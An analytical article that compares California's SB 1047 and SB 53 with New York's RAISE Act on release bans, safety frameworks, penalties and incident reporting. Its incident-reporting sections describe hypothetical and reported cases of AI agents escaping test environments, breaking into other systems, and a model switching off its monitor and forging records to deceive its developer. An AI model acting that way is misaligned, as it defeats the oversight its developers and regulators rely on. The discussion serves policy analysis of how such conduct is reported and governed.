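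The bill also treated a smaller model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would still have had no obligations, because its total spending was far below $100 million. The clause mainly stopped a large developer from avoiding the law by releasing a smaller model distilled from its biggest one.

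Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, describe reasonable protections against critical harm and against theft or misuse of the model, and describe in detail how the company would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The tests had to cover whether the model could escape its developer's control, and what might happen if someone modified it, ran it with more computing power or used it to build another frontier model.

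The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep the records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets and public safety, and send the published version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either office could then ask for a fuller copy, with only the redactions federal law required. The developer also had to review the protocol every year in light of its models' capabilities and the industry's best practices.

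These duties were lighter than SB 1047's. New York's bill did not require audits, the ability to shut a model down, or precautions before training. Like SB 1047, though, it covered a company's own use of its model, because it defined "deploy" as using a model as well as offering it to others. The definition had exceptions for training, developing or evaluating a model and for complying with the law.

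### The release ban

New York's ban was one 20-word sentence under the heading "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use". SB 1047's ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, whereas New York's applied if deploying the model would create such a risk.

The bill did not define "unreasonable", but it limited the harms for which a developer was responsible. Harm from a terrorist using a model to build a weapon counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the terrorist's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. As under SB 1047, offering a model with filters would have been easier to defend than publishing it for download.

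Other parts of the bill supported the ban. The developer's tests had to address the same question a court would ask, so its records would probably have been the main evidence in a lawsuit. The developer also had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deployment. If no available safeguard could do that, deploying the model would have violated both this duty and the ban. Deleting only the ban would therefore have changed less than it seems, but the final law contains neither the ban nor the safeguard duty.

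New York's attorney general could have sought a penalty for any breach of these duties, even before anyone was hurt, while SB 1047 reserved penalties for actual harm or an imminent threat. New York's maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million were lower than SB 1047's for the most expensive models. If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation.

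### Hochul's counter-proposal

Hochul opened the negotiations with a complete rewrite of the bill that was nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, but legislators would not accept so much weakening, and the talks seemed stalled for a time. Hochul had the stronger position because she could veto the bill and leave New York with no law.

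She gave two reasons for preferring California's approach. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the June bill's duties were not specific enough. In a public statement quoted by CDO Magazine, she said that the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

The objection that the ban was not specific enough has some merit. "Unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" left much for judges to interpret, and a developer could not have known in advance how much help with a bioweapon was too much. But the legislature could have kept the ban and let an agency define its terms, since the final law creates an agency with power to make rules. California's text is also not very specific on the most important point, because it lets each company set its own danger thresholds.

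Uniformity is a good argument for most of the final law, because developers save effort by publishing one framework for both states and the public loses little. It is a weaker reason to drop the ban, because avoiding unreasonably risky releases in both states does not require a second set of documents.

The lobbying was partly about whether SB 53 was the most a state should require. Bores said some in industry had tried to present it as a ceiling, while he and Gounardes saw it as a first step. Gounardes complained of "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Route Fifty does not trace particular changes in New York to particular companies, but industry gained a lot because Hochul started from SB 53. For example, New York's definition of catastrophic risk now has the exclusions that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had sought in SB 53,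 and companies did not have to win them again in Albany.

Hochul signed the bill eight days after President Trump issued an order against burdensome state AI laws, as Alston & Bird note.

### What the sponsors won and lost

The sponsors got Hochul to accept several changes to California's text. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of 15 days. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York also created an oversight office.

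This small change of wording may matter. Under SB 53, vague promises are safer for a company than precise ones. In New York, vagueness also carries a risk, because a framework without detail may not comply, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant one. The benefit depends on how much detail the courts expect, and a detailed description of a lax policy would still be lawful.

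Route Fifty counts two major losses: the ban itself and the use of computing costs to decide who must comply. Like SB 53's, the revenue threshold that replaced the cost test leaves a gap for well-funded start-ups. Route Fifty adds that the original test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where companies generally have lower revenue, but this was true only of those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

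It also reported that, in place of the ban, developers would have to include a warning in their safety plans. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) repeated this nine months later. The enacted text contains no such requirement. The nearest equivalent is the summary of test results in the transparency report. As in California, a company does not have to call the model unsafe there or explain why it is releasing the model.

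Some less prominent provisions were also removed. Developers no longer have to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and the attorney general no longer has an express right to see a nearly complete safety plan. These changes will make it harder for the state to tell whether a company's published summary is fair.

The final law is stricter than the June bill in a few respects. The June bill banned only knowingly false or misleading statements, while the final law, like SB 53, also bans careless ones. Large developers must now send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The casualty threshold also fell, from at least 100 people to more than 50.

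| Subject | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No |
| Required safeguards | Those appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Those in the company's own framework | Same as SB 53 |
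| Test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Yes | No | No |
| State access to the full safety plan | On request | No provision | No express right, but the new office may require companies to submit frameworks |
| Registration with the state | No | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Whistleblower rules | No | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

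### The amendment of March 2026

Gounardes himself introduced the bill that repealed and replaced the June text of his act. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is dated 8 January and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

New York's release ban was apparently in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment repealing it. The June text took effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026 if one counts from her signature on 19 December, and she signed the amendment on 27 March. The attorney general had little reason to enforce the ban during that time, since the state's leaders had already agreed to repeal it.

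New York's main addition to California's model is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT does the jobs that California divides between its Office of Emergency Services and its Department of Technology. From 2028, it must report every year on safety incidents and suggest any updates to the law.

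DIGIT also has slightly more control over what it receives. California lets a large developer choose a reasonable alternative to quarterly summaries of its internal risks, but New York requires DIGIT to agree to the alternative.

More importantly, DIGIT may adopt the regulations needed to implement the law, and it may consider new reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Examples in the law include further information after an incident and the submission of frameworks to the office.

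This power could bring back some of what the two legislatures gave up. An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to publish their reasons for deploying a model. DIGIT could probably adopt a similar rule, because it would be a publication requirement. DIGIT probably could not restore the release ban by rule, since the law does not require it to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

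Large developers pay the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. The department divides these costs among them in "pro rata shares", but the law does not specify whether a share depends on revenue, the number of models or something else. If only a handful of companies register, each could pay a substantial part of the office's budget.

Under the new text of the RAISE Act, a repeat offender faces a maximum penalty of $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. The new text omits the June bill's provision for injunctions but leaves remedies under other laws in place, so the attorney general may still be able to get a court order through those laws.

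In September 2026, the New York attorney general's office drew attention to a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). New York did not copy California's whistleblower rules, and the portal does not by itself protect employees from dismissal.

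### A condition that a company meets by filing

Section 1428 of the new law requires the disclosure statement described earlier. Under the codified text in Public.Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a large developer must have a statement and have paid its share of the costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, even if only part of this happens in New York.

The statement gives the company's identity, every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three people who can be contacted about the law. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners with at least 50%. Few large public companies have an owner that size, so many of their lists will be empty. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model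 changes hands or the information changes materially.

The condition does not depend on what the model can do. Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, finds that volunteers with the model do much better at planning a bioweapon. The company still meets the condition if it files its names, addresses and owners as usual. A company with a harmless model fails to meet it if it forgets to renew its statement.

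DIGIT might be able to ask for more, such as test results, under a broad reading of the requirement that the statement contain "all the information required by the office". Even then, section 1428 would not be an evaluation gate, because the law sets no safety standard for the statement and does not provide for DIGIT to reject one over alarming results.

The penalty is also small for a rule that the legislature phrased as a prohibition. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, and collect any costs it owes. Fines for a full year without registration would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have to register. The attorney general could perhaps add a penalty for failing to submit a required document, but section 1428 does not give anyone the power to take an unregistered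 model offline.

Registration still has some practical value. It makes a developer decide whether the law applies to it, which outsiders often cannot tell. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can notice who is missing. The state will also know whom to call in an emergency.

### Preparations for January 2027

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT also handles incident reports and can fine companies over their disclosure statements, while the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

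Both offices are still new. DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September, just over three months before the law was due to take effect. Clark (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* that she spoke of a new "sheriff of AI street" at the same event.

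Attorney General Letitia James announced her AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on 17 November. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, and James said hiring was under way. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also cover privacy, cybersecurity, online scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users and AI-generated intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Those subjects affect far more people directly and will probably produce more complaints than a law about a few large developers.

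The state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in January 2026, with $30 million from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and other donors. In a statement SUNY published, Secunda argued that building trust in AI required "independent, rigorous research that can test systems". Hochul gave more details on 10 November. Spangler (2026) reports in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that the centre will test frontier models, study how they work and train safety experts.

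Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reports a staff of about 80 scientists and an additional $25 million in the budget from SUNY and the state. The scientists will use Empire AI, the state's $500 million computing centre in Buffalo, and Hochul wants them to start by the new year. Their projects include finding ways to stop AI agents from escaping companies' closed test environments and working out how best to evaluate companies' safeguards.

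Hell Gate also reports that companies will have to submit their safety frameworks to the state and that the centre's researchers will assess them. The statute only requires companies to publish the frameworks, but DIGIT can require submission by rule.

The RAISE Act does not require companies to use outside testers, and the centre could partly fill that gap. But the law gives the centre no right to examine a model before release. Unless companies offer early access, its scientists will have to test models that the public is already using. A bad result would not stop a release, though it could help the attorney general show that a company had misled the public about a risk or broken its own framework.

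### Kill switches and a second RAISE Act

At the September press conference, Hochul also suggested that the state might look into AI "kill switches", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards called the announcement an about-face for a governor who had weakened the same law a year earlier. The announcement followed several cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. According to Spangler, Newsom had recently included kill switches in his own proposals. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

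Hochul did not commit to requiring a shutdown mechanism. DIGIT probably could not require one by itself, since such a duty goes well beyond reporting or publication. The legislature would have to pass another law.

Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. This would reverse one of the concessions of 2025, because a company that spent heavily but had no revenue would have to comply. Developers would have to report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.

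Ben Snyder of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, considers the examiners among the bill's most important provisions. He told StateScoop that regulators and the public now depend largely on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who speak out, sometimes losing their careers as a result. He cited an inquiry into AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning platform, in July 2026. Outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to company information. This is a strong argument for giving examiners a legal right to information, which the RAISE Act does not provide.

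The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a company uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. This would restore some of the power the state gave up in 2025, since a judge could again keep a dangerous model off the market. A court order could also come before a release if the state learned of the danger in time, whereas a kill switch is useful mainly once a model is running.

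BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reports that companies would have to assess their risks every 90 days. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a first violation lasting ten days could cost as much as the June 2025 bill's maximum penalty for a first violation. In early November the proposal was before the Senate Rules Committee. It belongs to the 2025–26 session, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again in January.

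## Which safety incidents must be reported, how soon and to whom?

Developers file incident reports to tell the state what went wrong after a model's release or during internal use. SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act require these reports, but the list of reportable events has shrunk. SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill covered events that made a catastrophe more likely, whereas under the enacted laws most events must be reported only if they have caused harm.

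### Events that raised the risk

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- a covered model acted on its own in a way that no user had requested;
- someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
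- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

A theft of weights was reportable even if the thief had not yet done anything with them. The word "demonstrably" excluded trivial events. For example, a chatbot that sent an email nobody had asked for would have been acting on its own but would not have made mass casualties more likely.

New York's June 2025 bill used a similar test, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. An incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Bill Richling, a spokesman for Senator Gounardes, told the outlet this could include events that had not yet caused harm.

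### How SB 53's definition narrowed

SB 53 initially had four categories of "critical safety incident" in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a fifth that month, for a model reaching a danger threshold set by its developer. By 5 September, legislators had dropped the fifth category and narrowed three of the original four.

| Event | Reportable in July 2025 | Reportable under the enacted law |
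|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies the weights without authorisation | Always | Only if this results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | If harm results | If harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | If this causes death, injury or property damage | Only if this causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always | Only if this also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
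| A model reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Always | No |

The threshold category would have required a company to tell the attorney general within 15 days if its own tests found a dangerous capability, but it would not have stopped the company from releasing the model.

The enacted law also drops property damage from the loss-of-control category. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $400 million worth of a bank's records, the July text would have covered the incident. The enacted law does not, unless someone is injured or the agent's deception makes the event reportable. The catastrophic-risk category probably would not apply, because the damage is below its $1 billion threshold.

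The best-documented objection to the July definition comes from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Its letter of 21 August, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), gave the example of an employee who briefly gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. The company would have had to report this as "unauthorised access". The group predicted that such rules would lead to over-notification without making anyone safer.

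That criticism of the July wording is fair, but addressing it did not require an injury condition. In the same few weeks, legislators limited the deception category to events that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Applying that limit to access to weights would have excluded the clerical error while still covering the theft.

It is not clear who asked for the injury condition. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the outlet asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

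Supporters of stricter rules objected most to the change on stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag" and said that New York's bill had closed the gap. The final RAISE Act reopened it by copying California's definition. The 72-hour deadline that the sponsors won therefore covers far fewer events than they originally wanted.

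### Deception before any harm

Deception is the only category that can apply before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a clause like this determines whether a developer has to report an event before harm occurs.

The exception for tests is sensible because developers often test whether their models will deceive them, and the state would learn little about real use from a report every time one does. But the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so a company can't rely on it if a model tricks its monitors during an ordinary test of programming skill.

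The model must also use deception against its developer. The category does not apply if the model deceives a customer's security team without subverting the developer's controls. The law does not define "deceptive techniques", even though a model's false account of its work may be a mistake.

The hardest condition to interpret is that the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law lists evading a developer's control as dangerous conduct, so one could argue that any successful deception by a very capable model meets the condition. A company could reply that it sees no plausible route from this deception to 50 deaths. The company makes that judgment first, and if it decides that the event does not qualify, the state may never hear about it.

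### When the clock starts

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | Learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns of facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
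| Recipient of the ordinary report | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a company sees strong signs of a reportable incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March. In New York, the report is due on 4 March if those signs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, it might not be due until 4 April if "discovering" an incident means confirming it.

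In August 2025, the Business Software Alliance complained that it was unclear whether the deadline ran from when a company suspected, reasonably believed or confirmed an incident. It also argued that even a 15-day deadline would divert staff from dealing with the incident. New York's wording specifies the starting point, though probably in a way the group would dislike. From January 2027, a company operating in both states will have to meet New York's deadline anyway.

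The 24-hour report goes to a different recipient, a suitable authority such as the police or a public safety agency. A developer must make this report if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed this rule in July because it doubted that the attorney general could respond quickly enough. In the committee's example, a company that detects that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon would alert law enforcement at once and still have 15 days to send the ordinary report.

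Because of later changes to the definition of a "critical safety incident", the 24-hour rule mostly does not require the early warning that its wording suggests. Most incidents now qualify only after they have caused harm, so the bioweapon in the committee's example would probably not trigger the duty to report until it had hurt someone. The rule can still help if an attack has begun and more people are in danger, or if a model's deception creates the danger.

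### Who sees the reports

Until the last days of the session, California's bill would have sent the reports to the attorney general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the 2 September text still lists the attorney general as the recipient, while the summary of the 5 September text lists the Office of Emergency Services. The state's Department of Justice had estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to handle reports, investigate and enforce the law.

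The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, although the penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. An initial report can be very short. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. It may, but need not, amend the report if it learns more.

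Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Outside reports could be valuable because companies' automated systems miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. SB 1047 would have exempted safety plans and audit reports but not incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. In New York, DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Unlike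 the California agencies, it can decide for itself how much weight to give trade secrets.

A company may eventually be able to report to the federal government instead of the state. Each state's agency can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer that follows those rules then complies with the state's. The New York State Senate's text requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time. California has no such requirement, so its agency might not see reports about California companies unless federal officials share them.

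The public will get only anonymised, aggregated annual summaries. California's first is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from 1 January 2028. The Assembly committee had wanted summaries because decision-makers might otherwise overlook serious risks that only one office knew about. But CalMatters points out that because the summaries are anonymised, the public will not learn which models were involved.

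Anonymity will also be hard to maintain. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies covered by SB 53 when Newsom signed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A useful description of a single incident could easily reveal which company was responsible, so officials may have to leave out details that other developers could learn from.

### Three cases

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of Heron, the hypothetical model that gave volunteers substantial help in planning a bioweapon, but nobody has been hurt. SB 1047 would have required the company to tell the attorney general within 72 hours, and the July version of SB 53 would have required it to do so within 15 days. Under both enacted laws, the company does not have to report the theft unless it has promised to in its own framework. If the thieves later use Heron in an attack that injures someone,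 the duty to report begins when the company discovers the connection, which might be long after the state could have prepared for the attack.

In the second case, an AI agent is writing software for its own developer and switches off the program that monitors it. If the agent did this openly to free up memory, the event is probably not reportable, because the agent deceived nobody. If it also forged records to make the monitor appear to be running, it deceived its developer during real work. The July text would have required a report on those facts alone. Under the enacted laws, the company must also decide whether the forgery shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 did not require deception, but it would have required a report only if the event made a critical harm demonstrably more likely.

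A near miss in an AI company's laboratory is less likely to be reportable. If a model broke out of a sealed test environment and an engineer cut its connection before it reached the internet, SB 1047 might have covered this as a critical failure of controls. SB 53 would not count it as a loss of control because nobody was injured, and the July version would have required injury or property damage. The deception category might apply if the model hid what it was doing, but not if the company had designed the test to provoke that behaviour.

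AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. If nobody was injured, California law would have required a report only if the damage was enormous or the agents had deceived their developer in the way the law describes.

### The case for narrow definitions

The aviation safety reports that NASA collects include near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close together, because the same mistake may kill people next time. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

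Researchers and governments disagree about whether an AI "incident" should include events that nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes them, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union's AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened. The EU's list of harms is broader than California's because it includes violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment. Its reporting deadlines are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

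There are good reasons to keep the list of incidents that companies must report short. Somebody has to read the reports, and the expert group had warned that minor reports can hide serious ones. Near misses are also hard to define and count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which nobody has settled. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because reporting to NASA is voluntary. A company that faces a penalty for failing to report has a stronger claim to know exactly what it must report.

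But the fear of too many reports is less convincing when a law applies to so few companies. Even if each of the five developers reported an event every week, the state would receive only 260 reports a year. The greater danger is that it will receive almost none, because catastrophes are rare. A system that mostly records completed harm will therefore produce little of the evidence the expert group wanted. A state could keep the compulsory list narrow but add serious thefts of model weights to it, and give some protection to companies that voluntarily report near misses.

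### What has become public so far

Developers have had to report incidents in California since 1 January 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. By early December 2026, the state appeared to have published no incident reports or statistics. This is weak evidence of how many reports it has received, since individual reports are confidential and the first summary is not yet due. New York's reporting duty has not yet taken effect, so there will be no figures from its law before 2027.

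In September 2026, amid alarm over "rogue AI incidents", Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The confidentiality rules leave the public no official way to check whether developers reported any of those incidents to the state.

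## Could a model that fails a dangerous-capability test be released under each text?

Under all five texts, a company could sometimes lawfully release a model after its own tests found a dangerous capability. Three would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The two enacted laws leave the decision to the company unless its own framework prohibits release.

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Kestrel with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $300 million. Its tests show that Kestrel gives expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people, and that an ordinary person could not find this help elsewhere. The company's safeguards stop most, but not all, attempts to get this help. The company wants to offer Kestrel to the public through its own servers. Kestrel exceeds every compute and cost threshold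 in the five texts, and the company's revenue is four times the revenue threshold in the enacted laws.

The safeguards' protection depends partly on how often someone can try to get past them. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after two blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10% until the person opens another account. A court judging whether the remaining risk was unreasonable would need details like these as well as the test score.

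### SB 1047 in April 2024

Under the California Legislature's April draft, Kestrel would not have qualified for the limited duty exemption once the tests found a hazardous capability. The company could still have released it with reasonable safeguards, unless there remained an unreasonable risk that someone "may be able to use" the capability to cause mass casualties. The release would have been hard to defend under that wording, because the company's own tests show that some people can get past the safeguards.

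The safety protocol was another obstacle. It had to give reasonable assurance either that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". Kestrel has such a capability, so the company would have had to rely on its safeguards. The draft did not specify whether safeguards that sometimes fail would be sufficient.

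The company would have made these judgments itself. It had to give the Frontier Model Division its protocol before training but did not have to publish anything. It would have described Kestrel's hazardous capability in its annual certification, on a date set by the division. The 30-day deadline for reporting test results applied only to models that earned the exemption, so the state might have heard sooner about a model that passed than about one that failed.

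Before any harm occurred, a court could have granted an injunction or ordered the company to delete Kestrel only if the threat was imminent. The draft listed civil penalties and full-shutdown orders in separate paragraphs that did not repeat this limit, so it is unclear whether the state could have obtained either before the threat was imminent.

The maximum penalties would have been 10% and then 30% of Kestrel's non-labour development costs, or $30 million and $90 million based on computing costs alone. Another $50 million in data and other non-labour costs would have raised them to $35 million and $105 million.

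### SB 1047 as passed

The California Legislature's final text banned the release if there was an unreasonable risk that Kestrel "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. This standard would have been easier to meet. The company could have argued that few people want to build a biological weapon, that fewer still would get past the filters, and that those who did would need materials and a laboratory. The attorney general could have replied that even a small chance of thousands of deaths is unreasonable. The bill did not settle how a court should weigh these arguments, so the company would have taken a serious legal risk by releasing Kestrel.

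The company would have published a redacted protocol before training and recorded its tests before release. It would have sent the attorney general the results in a signed statement within 30 days after Kestrel's first use outside training and testing.

Before any harm, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction without showing that the danger was imminent. A penalty required actual harm or an imminent threat. The calculation for Kestrel is simple:

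- **First violation:** 10% of $300 million, or $30 million.
- **Later violations:** 30% of $300 million, or $90 million each.

The bill based these figures on average cloud prices, so a company that trained the same model more cheaply on its own chips would have faced the same maximum. The state could also have sought damages.

It is unclear how a court would have counted violations. If the company released Kestrel in breach of the ban and was also careless with its safeguards, the state might have claimed two violations and up to $120 million. The company would have answered that one release is one violation. The bill capped the total penalty for related violations by auditors and computing providers, but not by developers.

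### The RAISE Act as passed

Under the New York State Senate's June 2025 text, the company would have decided whether releasing Kestrel complied with the ban and the safeguard duty, and a court could have disagreed later.

The bill's limits on responsibility for other people's attacks might have helped the company considerably. A terrorist's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists this condition among the bill's heightened liability requirements. After these test results, an attack using Kestrel would be foreseeable but might not be probable. If a court had read "probable" as "more likely than not", the ban would rarely have applied to misuse by terrorists. That reading fits poorly with a ban on unreasonable *risk*, but the bill did not rule it out.

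This text required the company to publish its protocol before deployment and keep detailed test records. It is the only one of the five texts that did not require the company to disclose the results, either publicly or to the state. The attorney general might have learned about Kestrel only from an employee or an outside researcher.

This gap would have weakened the bill's otherwise strong enforcement powers. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and a penalty before anyone was hurt. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, a third of what SB 1047 would have allowed for this model.

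### SB 53 and the final RAISE Act

Under both enacted laws, the company may release Kestrel if its own framework allows it. Neither law sets a limit on the remaining risk. Both mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but only in the legislature's findings. Failure to take due care is not grounds for a penalty.

The company must already have published its framework. By the day of release, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It can redact details that would help someone build a weapon. Under the enacted laws, the public would therefore learn about Kestrel's dangerous capability earlier than under any of the three previous texts, which is an advantage.

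The company could lawfully report in that summary that some attempts at misuse succeeded in its tests. But if it announced that its safeguards had prevented misuse, the attorney general could sue over a materially false or misleading statement.

In New York, the company must also have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid its share of the state's costs. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company could avoid the law by keeping a model out of the state entirely. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

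Either state's attorney general can seek a penalty before any harm occurs, but only for a breach of one of the listed duties. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in both states, about 0.3% of Kestrel's computing cost, compared with 10% under SB 1047. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations. Neither law expressly allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against the release.

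### If the framework forbids the release

Suppose the company has committed in its published framework not to release a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon if people can get past the safeguards. Releasing Kestrel would then be unlawful in both states and could bring a penalty, because the company must comply with its own framework.

This promise would be easier to enforce than SB 1047's release ban, because the attorney general would have to prove only that the company broke its own rule, not that the risk was unreasonable.

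If the company also falsely claimed in its transparency report that it had followed its framework, that claim could be a separate violation. California could then seek up to $2 million, and New York up to $4 million if the claim counted as a later violation, although neither law explains how to count violations. The combined $6 million would be 0.3% of the company's annual revenue.

Most rules will be harder to apply than this one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". A company that had promised not to release a model unless its safety committee found the risk acceptable could probably comply by getting the committee's approval. The company would still decide each time whether a model had passed, even though its framework would appear to contain an evaluation gate.

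It can also be unclear which of a company's documents is its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes how Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two documents might argue that a promise in its general safety policy is not part of its framework under SB 53. But the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that both documents qualify.

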